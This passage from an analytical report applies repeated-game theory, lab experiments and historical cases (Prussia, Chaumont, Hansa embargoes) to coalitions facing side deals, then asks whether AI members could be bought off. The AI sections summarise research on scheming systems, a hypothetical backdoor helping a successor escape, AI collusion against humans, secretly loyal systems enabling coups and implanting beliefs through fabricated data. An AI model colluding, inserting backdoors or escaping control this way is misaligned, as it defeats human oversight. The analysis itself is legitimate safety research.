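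One reason is that the threshold does not account for what a player loses by cooperating with someone who defects. Dal Bó and Fréchette calculate, as in the earlier three-member example, how confident a player must be in its partner before cooperating makes sense. They find that cooperation becomes common only when the required confidence is low. When δ is just above the threshold, cooperation is about as rare as in a game played once.

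Some players defect even under very favourable conditions. In one experiment with δ = 0.9 and payoffs equivalent to the 3, 2, 1 and 0 of the three-member table, about 70 per cent of players cooperated in the first round of the seventh game. If three pivotal members each independently held firm with that probability, all three would do so only about a third of the time.

Players also carry their experience from one partner to the next. Someone whose last partner had opened by cooperating was 12 percentage points more likely to cooperate with a new partner. A state that former allies have let down may therefore be harder to keep in the next coalition, however patient it is.

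The survey also covers games in which players cannot be sure what their partners did, as in a coalition whose members might be taking secret payments. In a 16-person experiment by Robert Feinberg and Christopher Snyder, the experimenters sometimes gave both players the low payoff regardless of their choices, so a bad result did not prove that anyone had cheated. Players cooperated in 68 per cent of their choices if they learned afterwards which results were artificial, and in 21 per cent if they did not. A later experiment gave each player a private report of the other's choice that was wrong 10 per cent of the time, and 61 per cent still opened by cooperating, compared with 65 per cent when the reports were accurate. Many of these players waited for two or three bad reports in a row before punishing. That preserves cooperation after a false report, but it would also let a coalition member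 take the leader's money once without being punished.

### A leader who can choose its victim

Cason and Mui use the divide-and-conquer game described earlier, which adds a leader who can split the players. Each player gets 8 in a round if the leader leaves them both alone. If the leader seizes wealth from one and shares it with the other, the victim gets 2 and the favoured player gets 9. If both resist, each gets 7 and the leader gets nothing, so the favoured player gives up 2 in that round by helping the victim.

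If the favoured player expected the leader to exploit both players forever after it failed to help the other player, it would resist at any δ above 1/4. But the leader might keep favouring the same player. Let q be the probability of that, and suppose one round of joint resistance would end the exploitation for good. With δ = 7/8, which Cason and Mui used in one version, a favoured player who cares only about its own payoff resists only if q is below about 0.82, because a player whom the leader always favours earns 9 per round, compared with 8 once exploitation ends.

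The experiments involved 522 students in Australia and the United States. Some groups of three changed members after every round. Others stayed together for 8 rounds, for 50 rounds, or until an eight-sided die came up 8. In half of these arrangements, the two players facing the leader could each send the other a message about whether they intended to resist before they chose. The messages were not binding, and the leader could not read them. The table gives average rates after the first 20 rounds of each session.

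| How long the group stayed together | Joint resistance to a divisive seizure, no messages | With messages | Rounds in which the leader seized wealth, no messages | With messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One round | 7% | 15% | 93% | 75% |
| 8 rounds | 8% | 16% | 80% | 60% |
| Random ending (δ = 7/8) | 10% | 27% | 88% | 53% |
| 50 rounds | 14% | 22% | 67% | 44% |

With δ at 7/8, far above the threshold of 1/4, repetition alone made no statistically significant difference to how often leaders seized wealth. Keeping groups together for fifty rounds did reduce seizures. Messages reduced them in every arrangement, although the evidence was weaker for groups that stayed together for 8 rounds. Seizure rates also varied widely between sessions with identical rules, ranging from 40 to 100 per cent across the six sessions with a random ending and no messages. A game with many equilibria could easily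 produce such a spread.

Leaders used repetition too. Cason and Mui looked at 8-round games in which the leader seized wealth in at least six rounds. When only the favoured player had resisted the first seizure, the leader made that player the next victim in 8 cases out of 9. Even after joint resistance, the leader targeted the favoured player next in 10 cases out of 13.

To test whether fear of this treatment discouraged resistance, Cason and Mui shuffled the two players' labels after every round, so the leader could not tell who had resisted. In the later rounds, resistance by favoured players rose from 13 to 30 per cent and joint resistance rose from 8 to 25 per cent. The shuffling made players harder to single out but did not change their patience or the leader's offer.

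The messages worked mainly when they came from the favoured player. Joint resistance followed at most 4 per cent of the time when only the victim announced that it would resist, and between 48 and 70 per cent of the time when both players did. The favoured player already had little doubt that the victim was willing to resist, so it learned little from the victim's message. This suggests that a coalition gains more from a private assurance by the member who has been offered a deal than from declarations by those the leader has threatened.

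In a one-round version of the game where leaders could read the messages, players sent different messages than they did in private, and leaders used them to decide whom to exploit. A coalition therefore gains from hiding its discussions, though it may need to see the terms of a side deal to punish it.

Cason and Mui's 2014 article keeps the main conclusion that repetition alone is far from sufficient. But the leader in their game can never win permanently. In the experiments described earlier, where victory could be permanent, a longer future made some players more willing to fight.

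### Prussia's two bargains with France

On 5 April 1795, Prussia left the war against revolutionary France and signed a separate peace at Basel. Its treasury was nearly empty, Britain had stopped subsidizing the Prussian army, and it wanted troops in the east, where Russia and Austria were dividing the rest of Poland. In the notation used here, Prussia's c was low. The immediate gain, b, was that it no longer had to pay for a war in the west. France kept the Prussian lands it had occupied west of the Rhine, but a secret article promised Prussia compensation elsewhere if France kept them permanently. That compensation and the prospect of a neutral northern Germany under Prussian protection made up r.

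France kept this bargain. In the German territorial settlement of 1803, Prussia received Hildesheim, Paderborn and part of Münster, among other lands, and gained several times as many subjects as it had lost. Prussia had not been pivotal in 1795, since Austria fought on until 1797 and went to war again in 1799 and 1805. As long as France might have to fight Austria, it had good reason to keep rewarding Prussia for staying neutral.

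The second bargain came after Napoleon had defeated the Austrians and Russians at Austerlitz on 2 December 1805. Prussia had been preparing to join them. Its envoy, Haugwitz, had gone to present Prussia's demands to Napoleon but instead signed an alliance with him on 15 December. Under this treaty and a harsher version of February 1806, Prussia received Hanover, which belonged to the British king. In return it gave up Ansbach, Cleves and Neuchâtel and closed the North Sea ports to British ships. Britain responded by seizing Prussian merchant ships and declaring war.

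This deal brought Prussia heavy losses at once, and its value depended on keeping Hanover. In the summer of 1806, Napoleon offered to return Hanover to Britain as part of a general peace. The news reached Berlin in early August, and Prussia mobilised within days. On 14 October, the French destroyed Prussia's main armies at Jena and Auerstedt. Prussia lost about half its territory in the peace signed at Tilsit in July 1807.

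Austerlitz made Prussia's friendship less useful to Napoleon. With Austria out of the war, he could hope to gain more by trading Hanover for peace with Britain than by keeping his word to Prussia. The reputation France had built over ten years was a poor guide to how it would behave once it no longer needed Prussian neutrality. This is the commitment problem described earlier, although Napoleon's victory was not yet complete and Prussia could still fight, though badly.

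Prussia's patience is much harder to judge. The peace of 1795 lasted about eleven years. A government with an annual δ of 0.9 gives those years 69 per cent of the total weight, and might have accepted the deal even if it had foreseen its defeat in 1806. With δ = 0.99, they get only about 10 per cent, but a government that patient would also have given weight to the years after Tilsit. Prussia rejoined the war against Napoleon in 1813 and gained large territories on the Rhine in the peace settlement of 1815. Because it recovered from its defeat in less than a decade, the case is poor evidence about irreversible victories.

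### The terms of the Treaty of Chaumont

By early 1814 the allies had invaded France, and Napoleon's best hope was to make peace with one of them separately. Britain, Austria, Russia and Prussia tried to prevent this with the Treaty of Chaumont. It bears the date 1 March 1814, although the ministers signed it about a week later. Hansard, the record of debates in the British Parliament, prints the text. Each power signed separately with each of the other three, and they agreed that:

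- each would keep 150,000 men in the field, not counting garrisons, if France refused their terms;
- none would negotiate or make peace with France except by common consent;
- Britain would pay the other three £5 million for 1814, in equal shares;
- each could attach officers to the others' armies to report on military events.

The subsidy raised c for the three continental powers. Britain was to pay it monthly, about £139,000 to each ally, so an ally that left would lose the remaining payments. A single payment at the start of the year would have given the allies less reason to stay. The attached officers also made it harder for an army to stop fighting without its allies noticing.

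The treaty also covered the peace. If France later attacked one of the four powers, each of the others would send 60,000 men. Britain could instead hire foreign troops or pay £20 a year for each infantryman and £30 for each cavalryman, which comes to £1.3 million for the full contingent. This let Britain, the richest member, contribute money, which it could most easily spare. The alliance was to last twenty years, with talks about an extension three years before it expired. The long term and the possibility of renewal made the last period distant and uncertain, which helps to prevent unravelling, whether or not the ministers saw it that way.

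Chaumont's ban on a separate peace was hardly tested, because Paris surrendered on 31 March and Napoleon abdicated in April. The allies were also winning by then, and a member has much less reason to take a side deal from a leader that will probably lose. The treaty shows what experienced governments thought was needed to hold a coalition together, but it is weak evidence that the same terms would have held a losing coalition together.

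After defeating Napoleon, the allies quarrelled over Poland and Saxony. On 3 January 1815, ten months into their twenty-year commitment, Britain and Austria signed a secret defensive alliance with France against Russia and Prussia. When Napoleon returned from Elba in March, the four powers renewed their alliance against him, again promising 150,000 men each. Their patience is unlikely to have changed much between January and March, but the danger from France had grown, which made each ally's help more valuable.

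### Merchants who had to keep an embargo

Medieval merchants abroad faced a smaller version of the coalition's problem. A local ruler could confiscate their goods, and their main defence was to stop trading with him. The leader here is an abusive ruler rather than a rising power, and a side deal is an offer of special terms to a merchant who breaks the embargo. *Coordination, Commitment, and Enforcement* (Greif, Milgrom and Weingast, 1994) uses a repeated-game model to argue that merchant guilds enabled rulers to commit to protecting foreign traders. Greif's later chapter *Securing Property Rights from the Grabbing Hand of the State* presents the argument with more history.

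When trade is large, one merchant's threat to stay away does little to deter a ruler from robbing him. Suppose a ruler with discount factor δ = 0.9 collects 1 per year in tax from each of 100 merchants and can seize goods worth 20 from any of them. The future tax from one merchant is worth 9, so the ruler gains by robbing him if the others keep coming. If all 100 would leave, the ruler would lose future tax worth 900, far more than the 20 he could seize.

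A successful embargo makes the merchants who break it more valuable to the ruler. If trade with the only remaining merchant is worth 10 per year to him, robbing that merchant would lose him 90 in future trade. His promise of special terms is therefore believable, at least while the embargo lasts. His promises become more credible as the embargo tightens, whereas a leader's promises usually become less credible as the coalition collapses. Merchants are therefore most tempted to break the embargo when it is working.

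A guild could counter a ruler's side deals by punishing members who accepted them. Guilds often controlled valuable privileges at home, such as the exclusive right to retail trade or exemption from tolls, and a member who broke an embargo could lose them. Suppose a very patient merchant gets 3 per year by respecting the embargo and fully trusts a ruler's offer of 5 per year. He breaks the embargo unless expulsion from the guild would cost him at least 2 per year. The guild can impose this punishment without defeating the ruler, and the ruler cannot easily prevent it because it takes place in the merchant's home town.

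Genoa policed its embargoes closely. It banned trade with Tabriz, in Persia, after the ruler there confiscated Genoese goods in 1340. Three years later, a merchant named Tommaso Gentile fell ill on his way to China and took the shortest route home, through Tabriz. His father had to defend him before the city's board of overseas trade. The board acquitted Gentile because illness had forced him to take that route and he had carried no merchandise.

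The German merchants in Bruges lacked this kind of discipline at first. In 1280 they and most of the other foreign merchants moved their trade to nearby Aardenburg in protest at their treatment, and returned two years later under a new agreement. Bruges then respected the rights of the well-organised Italians and Spaniards but ignored its promises to the Germans. The Germans' local office, the Kontor, had no power over German merchants outside Bruges, who might have broken another embargo by coming to trade.

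The German towns gradually acquired that power. When they imposed an embargo on Norway in 1284, Bremen refused to take part, so the others excluded its merchants from every Kontor. The Germans boycotted Bruges again from 1307 to 1309, this time without other nations, and Bruges kept the resulting agreement for decades. In 1358 the Hansa, by then a formal league of German towns, imposed another embargo and threatened any town or merchant that broke it with permanent exclusion. Bruges offered trade privileges to Cologne, a Hansa member, and to Kampen, a non-member, but only Kampen accepted. Bruges came to terms in 1360.

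Kampen and Cologne make an unusually good comparison because the same ruler approached both during the same embargo, and only Cologne could lose its membership. But the towns differed in other ways, such as size and trade, and the ruler may have offered them different terms.

Some embargoes succeeded without a formal guild. Around 1050, the Muslim ruler of Sicily doubled a tariff on the Maghribi traders, a group of Jewish merchants. They sent their goods to Tunisia instead, and he withdrew the increase after a year. In *Coordination, Compensation and the Expansion of Trade*, von der Fehr and Harbord (2011) also dispute Greif's theory. In their version of the model, a guild has to be able to restrict its membership, but it doesn't need to punish members for breaking an embargo. Bruges fits Greif's account well, since the city treated the Germans better after they learned to discipline one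 another. But the Germans were also learning to coordinate in the same period, so the two effects are hard to separate.

### Reading patience from history

In *Over the Horizon* (2017), his book on time horizons and rising powers, Edelstein describes a "now-or-later" dilemma. An established power can confront a rising one early, when doing so is easier but may prove unnecessary, or wait until the rising power's intentions are clearer but it is harder to stop. Short-sighted governments tend to wait, which in this report's notation means accepting b today and leaving the risk of s to their successors.

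His cases also include the European response to the rise of the United States. Britain made a series of concessions to the United States around 1900 and later gained a powerful ally. So accommodation that looks short-sighted can turn out well if the rising power proves tolerable, that is, if s is not much below c.

A government's choice alone does not reveal its δ. A state that refused a side deal may have been patient, or its partners may have quietly raised its c, so that it needed less patience to refuse. Similarly, Britain's concessions to Germany in the 1930s could reflect a government that gave little weight to the future or, as some historians argue, one that was trying to gain time to rearm. Letters and cabinet minutes may help distinguish these explanations, though ministers who want a deal for other reasons can always claim to be thinking of the long term.

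The choice of cases creates a further problem, because side deals look far safer in a history based on Bavaria than in one based on Prussia. Prussia is famous because its second bargain ended in catastrophe, and Chaumont because the coalition won. Bavaria, which gets less attention, sided with Napoleon in 1805, became a kingdom in 1806 and changed sides in October 1813, days before his defeat at Leipzig. It kept its royal title and remained much larger than before the wars.

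Many relevant cases may also be missing from the record, because some members refused offers in private and some leaders never made an offer because they expected a refusal. A coalition of very patient members with no interest in the leader's promises might face so few attempts to split it that historians would have little to study.

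## Whether AI members would be patient, and whether they could be divided

An AI system would have enough authority to count as a coalition member if a government let it run an embargo or command part of the country's defences. Historians have to infer a government's patience from its choices, but developers might be able to choose an AI system's patience, or at least test it in advance.

No published model seems to cover a rising power trying to buy off an AI member of a coalition. Several works cover similar cases, but applying them to this coalition is inference, as are the calculations. Saying that a system "wants" or "cares about" something here means only that it acts as though it does.

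### The closest existing work

*Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023) describes an AI "Leviathan", in which many AI agents pool their power to stop any one of them from seizing control. The arrangement is useless if one agent is stronger than the rest combined, and it would be catastrophic if the agents colluded against humans.

In *The Polarity Problem*, Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein model AI systems that can permanently disable one another. The front-runner's attack succeeds if it takes less time than the rival's lag plus the time needed to prepare a defence. Against a rival that is 15 days behind and needs 3 days to prepare, an attack that takes 6 days succeeds and one that takes 30 days fails. Additional rivals make attacking less attractive, and humans might keep some influence as part of a "strategic coalition". A contest that lasts only days leaves little time to punish a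 defector, so whether a member defects would depend mostly on what it expects to happen afterwards.

*Divide-and-Conquer Dynamics in AI-Driven Disempowerment* (Park and Tegmark, 2023) instead treats AI as the common threat and models why the people who face it fail to unite against it. One division it studies is between people who worry about AI's current harms and people who worry about its future ones. *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (2026) has formal results for one AI and one human. It leaves out strategies that play several AIs against each other because they are hard to formalise, but warns that even an AI aligned with humanity in general might encounter opportunities for side deals.

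The closest match to a side deal is in *Making deals with early schemers*, from the AI safety organization Redwood Research. A "schemer" is an AI system that strategically conceals goals its developers did not intend. An early schemer is too weak to take power itself, but it could help humans contain later systems or help a later system take over. Here the later system is the leader, and the humans and the early schemer are the potential coalition. The humans have a large advantage in bidding for the early schemer's help, because they already exist and can negotiate openly. An existing state or company would have the same advantage if it were the leader.

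### Two arguments that share a premise

The argument that an AI member would hold firm runs as follows:

1. The member gives distant outcomes nearly full weight.
2. It foresees that the leader, after defeating its partners, could turn on it next.
3. It therefore thinks the leader is unlikely to keep its word, so q is low.
4. The later payoff it expects from a side deal is below c, and it refuses.

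The argument that it would defect has the same first premise:

1. The member gives distant outcomes nearly full weight.
2. The leader promises it more in every later period than the coalition provides, so r is above c.
3. The member believes that the leader can bind itself, so q is high.
4. The later payoff it expects from a side deal is above c, and it accepts.

With c = 3, r = 5 and s = 0, an extremely patient member switches from one conclusion to the other when q passes 0.6. The main disagreement is therefore about the leader's credibility, but the shared premise about patience may also be false.

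Foresight does not settle the matter either, because a member that foresees betrayal will refuse, but one that expects its partners to sell may accept very little, as in the earlier examples of members approached one at a time. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) gives a general reason to expect a low q. It argues that agreements between AIs and humans would rest on mutual benefit, and that strong imbalances of power between human groups have generally turned out badly for the weaker side. The paper's concern is that humans would be the weaker side, but an AI member would be in the same position once it had helped a leader win completely.

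### Whether training produces concern for the far future

Developers train AI systems partly by scoring their behaviour. An *episode* is the stretch of behaviour that one score covers, such as an attempt at a programming task. A system might learn to care only about its score in the current episode. Redwood Research's *The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences* treats some form of reward-seeking as the most notable candidate for an unintended preference that developers could satisfy with few resources.

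A member like this plans only within the current episode. It ignores both the promised r and the harm that would follow if the leader won, so neither argument about patient members applies to it. If the leader can give it what it wants within the episode, it compares b = 8 with c = 3 and defects.

Joe Carlsmith's *Scheming AIs* (2023) considers systems whose goals extend beyond the episode. Such a system might seek high scores only to gain power later, for itself or for other AIs. It would satisfy the shared premise, but ordinary training won't necessarily produce such goals just because they are possible in theory.

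A system's time horizon might also change. *The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences* warns that short-sighted preferences may be unstable and be replaced by longer-term ones during deployment. A coalition that tested a system before deployment could then misjudge which offers would tempt it.

One system might not have a single level of patience. *A taxonomy of barriers to trading with early misaligned AIs* discusses systems that act as though they have different goals under different prompts or at different times. It argues that simple deals with them are still possible, provided they behave better when offered a deal and respond to whether the other side follows through. A promise not to seize power is much more demanding, because nearly every running instance that could do serious harm has to keep it for a long time. A promise to stay in a coalition would be similarly demanding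 if any instance could betray the coalition.

Developers might try to choose an AI's discount rate themselves. *We should probably install cheaply satisfied preferences within AIs* describes a hypothetical system that wants a tungsten cube to stay on a particular desk. The system discounts the future at 21 per cent a year, an annual δ of about 0.79, so half of the cube's total value to it comes in the first three years. With b = 8, c = 3, r = 5 and s = 0, a member with that δ holds firm if q is at most 0.34, compared with 0.59 for a member with δ = 0.99.

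The higher figure is not always the better target for developers, because impatience protects against deals that offer little now and a lot later. The best choice depends on which kind of offer the leader can make, and the leader can change its offer after learning what the developers chose.

### Replacement by a successor

AI developers often replace their systems with newer ones. Redwood Research expects an early schemer to foresee that more capable successors will make it obsolete. Whether this shortens its horizon depends on what it cares about.

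Suppose a system values a guaranteed payoff next year at 0.99 of the same payoff now, but has a 50 per cent chance of being replaced each year. If it cares only about what happens while it is running, its effective δ is about 0.5. If it cares about results in the world, such as the survival of a species or the spread of a technology, its δ remains 0.99. The table shows how each kind of system would respond to two offers, with c = 3 in both cases.

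| Offer | Cares only about its own operation | Cares about results after replacement |
|---|---|---|
| 8 now, nothing later | Defects | Holds firm |
| 1 now, an expected 4 in every later period | Holds firm | Defects |

The second offer assumes that replacement does not change the expected payments. In practice it probably would, because a system that no longer runs cannot withdraw its cooperation if the leader stops paying. A replaced member therefore needs a successor, an owner or an institution to enforce the deal.

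Redwood Research describes three ways a successor might advance an early system's goals: it might happen to have similar goals, it might reward the early system for its help, or the early system might influence its training. All three are doubtful. Goals that arise partly by chance may not recur, and developers can make recurrence less likely by changing the training data. The two systems cannot agree on a reward in advance. To shape its successor, the early system would have to work in secret, and the developers had failed to align the early system even while working openly.

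Carlsmith illustrates the second route with an imagined GPT-6 that inserts a backdoor to help a later GPT-8 escape, expecting GPT-8 to give GPT-6's goals some power in return. GPT-6 is like a coalition member that carries out its whole side of the bargain first. Its patience makes the reward worth waiting for but gives GPT-8 no reason to provide it.

### Members that want little

*Making deals with AI sounds crazy. Is it?*, an article in Transformer, points out that the usual kind of dealmaking requires one party to want something and the other to know what it is. A system that wants very little seems easy to win over, which could help either side.

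Suppose a member wants only permanent storage of its weights, the numbers set in training. If getting this in full is worth 1 to it, no offer can be worth more. The coalition already gives it 0.99, and it is 90 per cent confident that this will continue, so staying is worth about 0.89. The leader can win it over only if q is above 0.89. If the member had unlimited wants, the leader could promise it something worth 10, and a q of 0.09 would be enough.

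*The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences* recommends satisfying AIs' modest preferences partly because AIs that already have most of what they want are harder for an adversary to win over. Developers would withhold the benefit from a system they caught undermining their control. The scheme works less well if the system also has ambitious goals, because those goals may determine its behaviour once its modest preferences are satisfied.

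Developers would also have to find out what the system wanted. When the proposal's author offered Claude 4.6 Opus charitable donations and other small rewards, it generally denied having preferences of its own.

A member that wants little may also have little reason to resist the leader. *Notes on cooperating with unaligned AIs* considers systems that would be mostly satisfied with a millionth of the universe's resources or less. It predicts that such systems would get what they want in most futures where humans remain in control, even without a promise, because some people would probably choose to reward them for their help. If a victorious leader would also give the member what it wants, c, r and s are all nearly equal. A small immediate payment could then decide which side the member takes, however patient it is.

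### Whose patience counts

If a human owner makes the decision, the leader can take its offer to the owner. The AI system's patience then matters only through the advice it gives, unless the owner has delegated the decision or cannot enforce their choice.

Suppose the owner has δ = 0.5 and its AI system has δ = 0.99. Of the two offers in the table above, the owner would accept only the first and the system only the second. If leaving the coalition required both to consent, neither offer would succeed. A government could therefore make itself harder to split from the coalition by sharing the decision with a system whose patience differed from its own, provided it could not easily retrain or overrule that system.

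A party to a side deal may also lack the authority to make or accept an offer. *A taxonomy of barriers to trading with early misaligned AIs* notes that an outside group such as Redwood Research cannot promise what only an AI's developer controls, and that developers could train their AIs to refuse deals. An AI member trained this way would be harder to bribe, but the leader could still bribe its developer.

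Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, warns in *AI-Enabled Coups* that the head of an AI project could build systems secretly loyal to that person. Military robots with these loyalties might pass their security tests and later carry out a coup. A leader with such access to a member's systems would not need to persuade them with an offer, so their patience would not protect the coalition.

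### Copies with the same goals

A developer can run many copies of one AI system, so several members of a coalition might be copies. Whether the leader can divide them depends on whether their goals refer to the world or to themselves. Two copies that both want a forest preserved share a goal, but if each wants a high score for *itself*, their goals differ.

Suppose three copies are all pivotal and each produces 3 per period while the coalition holds. The leader credibly promises one of them 5 per period, which would leave the other two with nothing. If all three share a goal to which these payoffs contribute equally, the chosen copy compares 5 with the 9 they produce together and refuses. If it values only its own payoff, it compares 5 with 3 and accepts. To win over copies that share a goal, the leader would have to offer more than 9 in total, which removes the advantage of approaching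 them one at a time.

These copies have equivalent utilities in Ali and Liu's sense, so they act in effect as one member. This also means they are likely to make the same mistake. Suppose each member refuses an offer with probability 0.8. The table shows how likely the coalition is to survive if the leader makes that offer to all three members.

| Members needed to stop the leader | Three members that decide independently | Three copies that always decide alike |
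|---|---|---|
| All three | 51% | 80% |
| Any two | 90% | 80% |

Copies are therefore an advantage when every member is pivotal, but a disadvantage when the coalition could have survived losing one.

The leader might also be running copies of the same system that the coalition uses. If the leader's copies and the coalition's copies shared goals, they might cooperate with each other, and neither side's human owners could assume that their own system was loyal to them. A coalition worried about this could use systems trained differently from the leader's.

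Different goals may not prevent such cooperation. *A common sense case for mutually misaligned AGIs allying* argues that humans could not control superintelligent AIs by playing them off against each other. Each AI would expect the others to reason as it did, so they could conspire and share the gains without communicating. One reader replied that AIs with unrelated goals would also be misaligned with one another, while partly aligned AIs would form a natural coalition around their shared concern for humans. The reader added that misaligned AIs might form a coalition against that one.

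The essay's argument requires each AI to be confident that they all reason alike. Identical copies have much more reason for this confidence than systems from rival developers. But even identical copies may respond differently to different instructions, and reward-seeking copies may each want their own reward.

### Members that can read each other's code

In *Program Equilibrium* (2004), Moshe Tennenholtz studied players who submit computer programs that can read one another before choosing an action. In a one-round Prisoner's Dilemma, each player can submit a program that cooperates if the other program is an exact copy of itself and otherwise defects. If both submit this program, both cooperate, and a player who switched to a different program would only make the other defect.

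The same idea works in the three-member table from the start of the discussion. If each member submits a program that holds firm only when the other two are exact copies of it, each gets 2. A member that instead submitted a program that always defects would get 1 rather than 3, because the other programs would defect in the same round. Members therefore need no patience to sustain cooperation. But it is also an equilibrium for all three to submit programs that always defect, so inspection makes loyalty possible without guaranteeing it, as patience does in the folk theorem.

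Cooperating only with exact copies is fragile, since a harmless difference in wording would make two programs defect. Caspar Oesterheld's *Robust Program Equilibrium* (2019) replaces comparison with simulation. In the two-player game, his program cooperates with a small probability, and otherwise simulates how the other program would play against it and does the same. The small probability stops two such programs from simulating each other forever. If that probability is 5 per cent, a program that always defects averages 1.1 against his, while one that uses the same method averages 2.

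Code inspection also helps the leader. If the leader could submit a program that paid the member 5 in every later period, and could prove that it could never change the program, q would be 1. In the earlier example, no degree of patience kept a member loyal once q exceeded 0.6.

A coalition that can bind its members to refuse side deals should do so before the leader makes its first offer. Suppose the leader will offer 5 to one of three pivotal members, each equally likely to be chosen, and the other two will get nothing. Leaving b aside, a member that does not yet know whom the leader will choose expects 5/3, or about 1.7, if the coalition remains open to side deals. It would rather be bound and keep 3. Once the leader has named a member, that member would no longer agree to be bound.

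Carlsmith cites an example by Eliezer Yudkowsky in which such a promise supports a takeover. A system that secretly wants to maximise staples hides a commitment in its code to share the gains of a takeover. A second system, which wants to maximise paperclips, finds the commitment while checking the code and can verify it. Carlsmith adds that AIs often may not be able to interact this directly.

Present AI systems also differ from the short programs in these models. Their behaviour depends on billions of weights, and checking whether two files match is much easier than proving how either will behave. A member must also know that the file it inspected is the one in use and that no owner can replace it later. The last condition is especially hard for a victorious leader to meet. If the leader is a government with no code to inspect, the coalition's AI members might be able to make binding commitments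 to one another, but the leader could not make one to them.

### What proposals for deals with AI systems require

Several recent proposals address how humans could make promises that an AI system would believe. *Proposal for making credible commitments to AIs* describes an arrangement in which systems would be safe and useful for a fixed term, such as 2026 to 2028. Humans would pay them later, after checking that they had complied and would spend the payment acceptably. The proposal treats whether a credible promise would change the systems' behaviour as a separate question.

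*Notes on cooperating with unaligned AIs* shows how much distrust can reduce the value of an offer. Suppose humans sincerely offer a system half of all future resources, but have only a 50 per cent chance of following through. If the system halves the value again because it cannot fully trust the evidence, the offer is worth 12.5 per cent of future resources to it. In a side deal, the same doubts would give q = 0.25. With c = 3 and s = 0, the leader would have to promise an extremely patient member more than 12 per period. Redwood Research warns that implausibly generous offers may reduce credibility.

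AI systems also have unusual difficulty checking whether an offer is real, because their developers control much of what they see and can implant false beliefs by training them on fabricated documents. A coalition could use this to convince its AI members that the leader never keeps its word. But a member that knew this was possible would also have reason to doubt the coalition's promises, which would lower its c as well as its q. *A taxonomy of barriers to trading with early misaligned AIs* suggests that a system expert in AI research might be able to judge which evidence would be too difficult or expensive to fake.

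The same work favours payments that the system can verify quickly and that humans cannot take back. In a side deal, these would count towards b, which patient members usually value little unless they can invest the money. In the earlier calculation, the member with δ = 0.99 needed 300 to leave, but it would accept about 30 if it could safely earn 10 per cent per period. However, AI systems cannot currently own property, and a victorious leader might confiscate the investment.

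Redwood Research prefers to hold most of the payment in escrow until better tools can show whether the system kept its side of the deal. This could help a coalition deter secret side deals. Suppose an AI member will receive 20 in ten years unless investigators discover that it betrayed the coalition, and they would detect a betrayal with probability 0.7. If its δ is 0.95, the expected loss from betraying is worth about 8.4 today, enough to deter it from accepting a secret payment of 8. If its δ is 0.5, the expected loss is worth almost nothing. The coalition also has to survive for those ten years, so escrow gives little protection against a betrayal that would let the leader win at once.

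The leader also has to verify the member's side of a deal. It can easily see whether an AI system has opened a border to its goods, but not whether the system is still secretly helping the coalition. *A taxonomy of barriers to trading with early misaligned AIs* finds the same difference in deals between humans and AIs, where evidence that a system is misaligned is fairly easy to check immediately but a promise not to seize power is much harder to verify. A leader would therefore be more willing to make a deal for one visible act than for years of quiet cooperation.

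Someone must also enforce the payment. Redwood Research proposes a foundation whose trustees would represent the AI systems' interests, so a system would mainly have to trust the foundation rather than the company that made the offer. The institute LawAI argues for giving sufficiently advanced systems contract rights and other private-law rights. Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026) gives a reason to create such institutions early: some deals benefit both sides only while neither knows how the future will turn out.

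These are all proposals, and nobody has shown that they would hold when control of the future was at stake. They also suit the coalition better than the leader. If the coalition restrains the leader, independent courts and trustees may survive to enforce the coalition's promises to AI members. A leader that wins completely can ignore them, as it can any other outside guarantor.

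## How current AI systems behave in repeated games and in choices over time

Researchers have begun to test how language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, weigh future rewards and treat other players in games. The studies described here test parts of the situation this report covers separately, such as choices between sooner and later rewards, or promises between allies. None of them places a model in a coalition and has a dominant player pay it to leave.

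### Money now or more money later

The usual test of time preference is a series of forced choices between a smaller reward soon and a larger one later. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026) favours this method because it separates preference from effort, attention and planning.

In *EconEvals*, Fish, Shephard and colleagues (2025) tested 16 models released between May 2024 and November 2025. On behalf of a user, each model chose between $100 immediately and a larger sum after one month, six months, one year or five years. The researchers repeated every question 20 times and found the annual interest rate that best fitted the answers. A lower rate means more patience.

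GPT-5 mini had the lowest discount rate, at 3.8 per cent. Only Gemini 3 Pro Preview (11.3 per cent) and Claude 3.5 Sonnet (11.4 per cent) were above 8 per cent. If one period is a year, the lowest and highest rates correspond to a δ of about 0.96 and 0.9. Given the earlier offer of b = 8 and r = 5, with c = 3 and s = 0, a member as patient as GPT-5 mini would hold firm up to q = 0.56, and one as patient as Claude 3.5 Sonnet up to q = 0.49. All sixteen models would refuse the cash on its own but accept the slow deal that pays 1 now and an expected 4 in every later period. Differences in patience of this size matter less than what a model believes about the leader.

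However, the models were choosing for someone else. A good financial adviser, even an impatient one, compares $105 next year with what $100 would earn in a savings account. One would expect that comparison to give rates of about 4 or 5 per cent, so the test may measure sound advice rather than how a model would weigh rewards of its own. Nobody receives any money, whatever the model chooses. Fish and colleagues leave open whether the rates carry over to other settings.

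Incidental wording hardly changed the rates. When the researchers gave the user one of 36 names, the name had no significant effect, and the choice of model explained 97.9 per cent of the variation. Direct instructions had a much larger effect. In a separate test, the researchers told 15 of the models that the user wanted choices consistent with a particular annual rate between 1 and 20 per cent, and every model chose correctly at least 94 per cent of the time. One sentence in a prompt could therefore move a model's effective δ from 0.99 to about 0.82, which would lower the highest tolerable q from 0.59 to 0.38. When a model follows instructions this well, the relevant patience may be that of the person who writes them.

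Other tests give very different results. In *Temporal Preferences in Language Models for Long-Horizon Assistance* (2025), one model preferred 17 cents in a week to 20 cents in four weeks, and switched to the later amount only when the sooner one fell to 16 cents. This implies an annual rate of more than 1,000 per cent. When asked why it had switched, the model referred to how humans value rewards and to "hyperbolic discounting", a term from the study of human choice. It may have been reproducing what it had learned about people.

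Under hyperbolic discounting, a reward loses value quickly at first and more slowly as the delay grows. *Utility Engineering* (2025) had GPT-4o choose between $1,000 now and larger sums later, and its answers closely fitted a hyperbolic curve. A coalition member that discounts this way has no single discount factor δ. If it values a reward t years away at 1/(1 + 0.1t) of its full amount, it prefers $100 today to $108 next year, but $108 in eleven years to $100 in ten. It might sincerely agree to refuse a future side deal and then accept once the money is available, so a coalition would have reason to bind it early.

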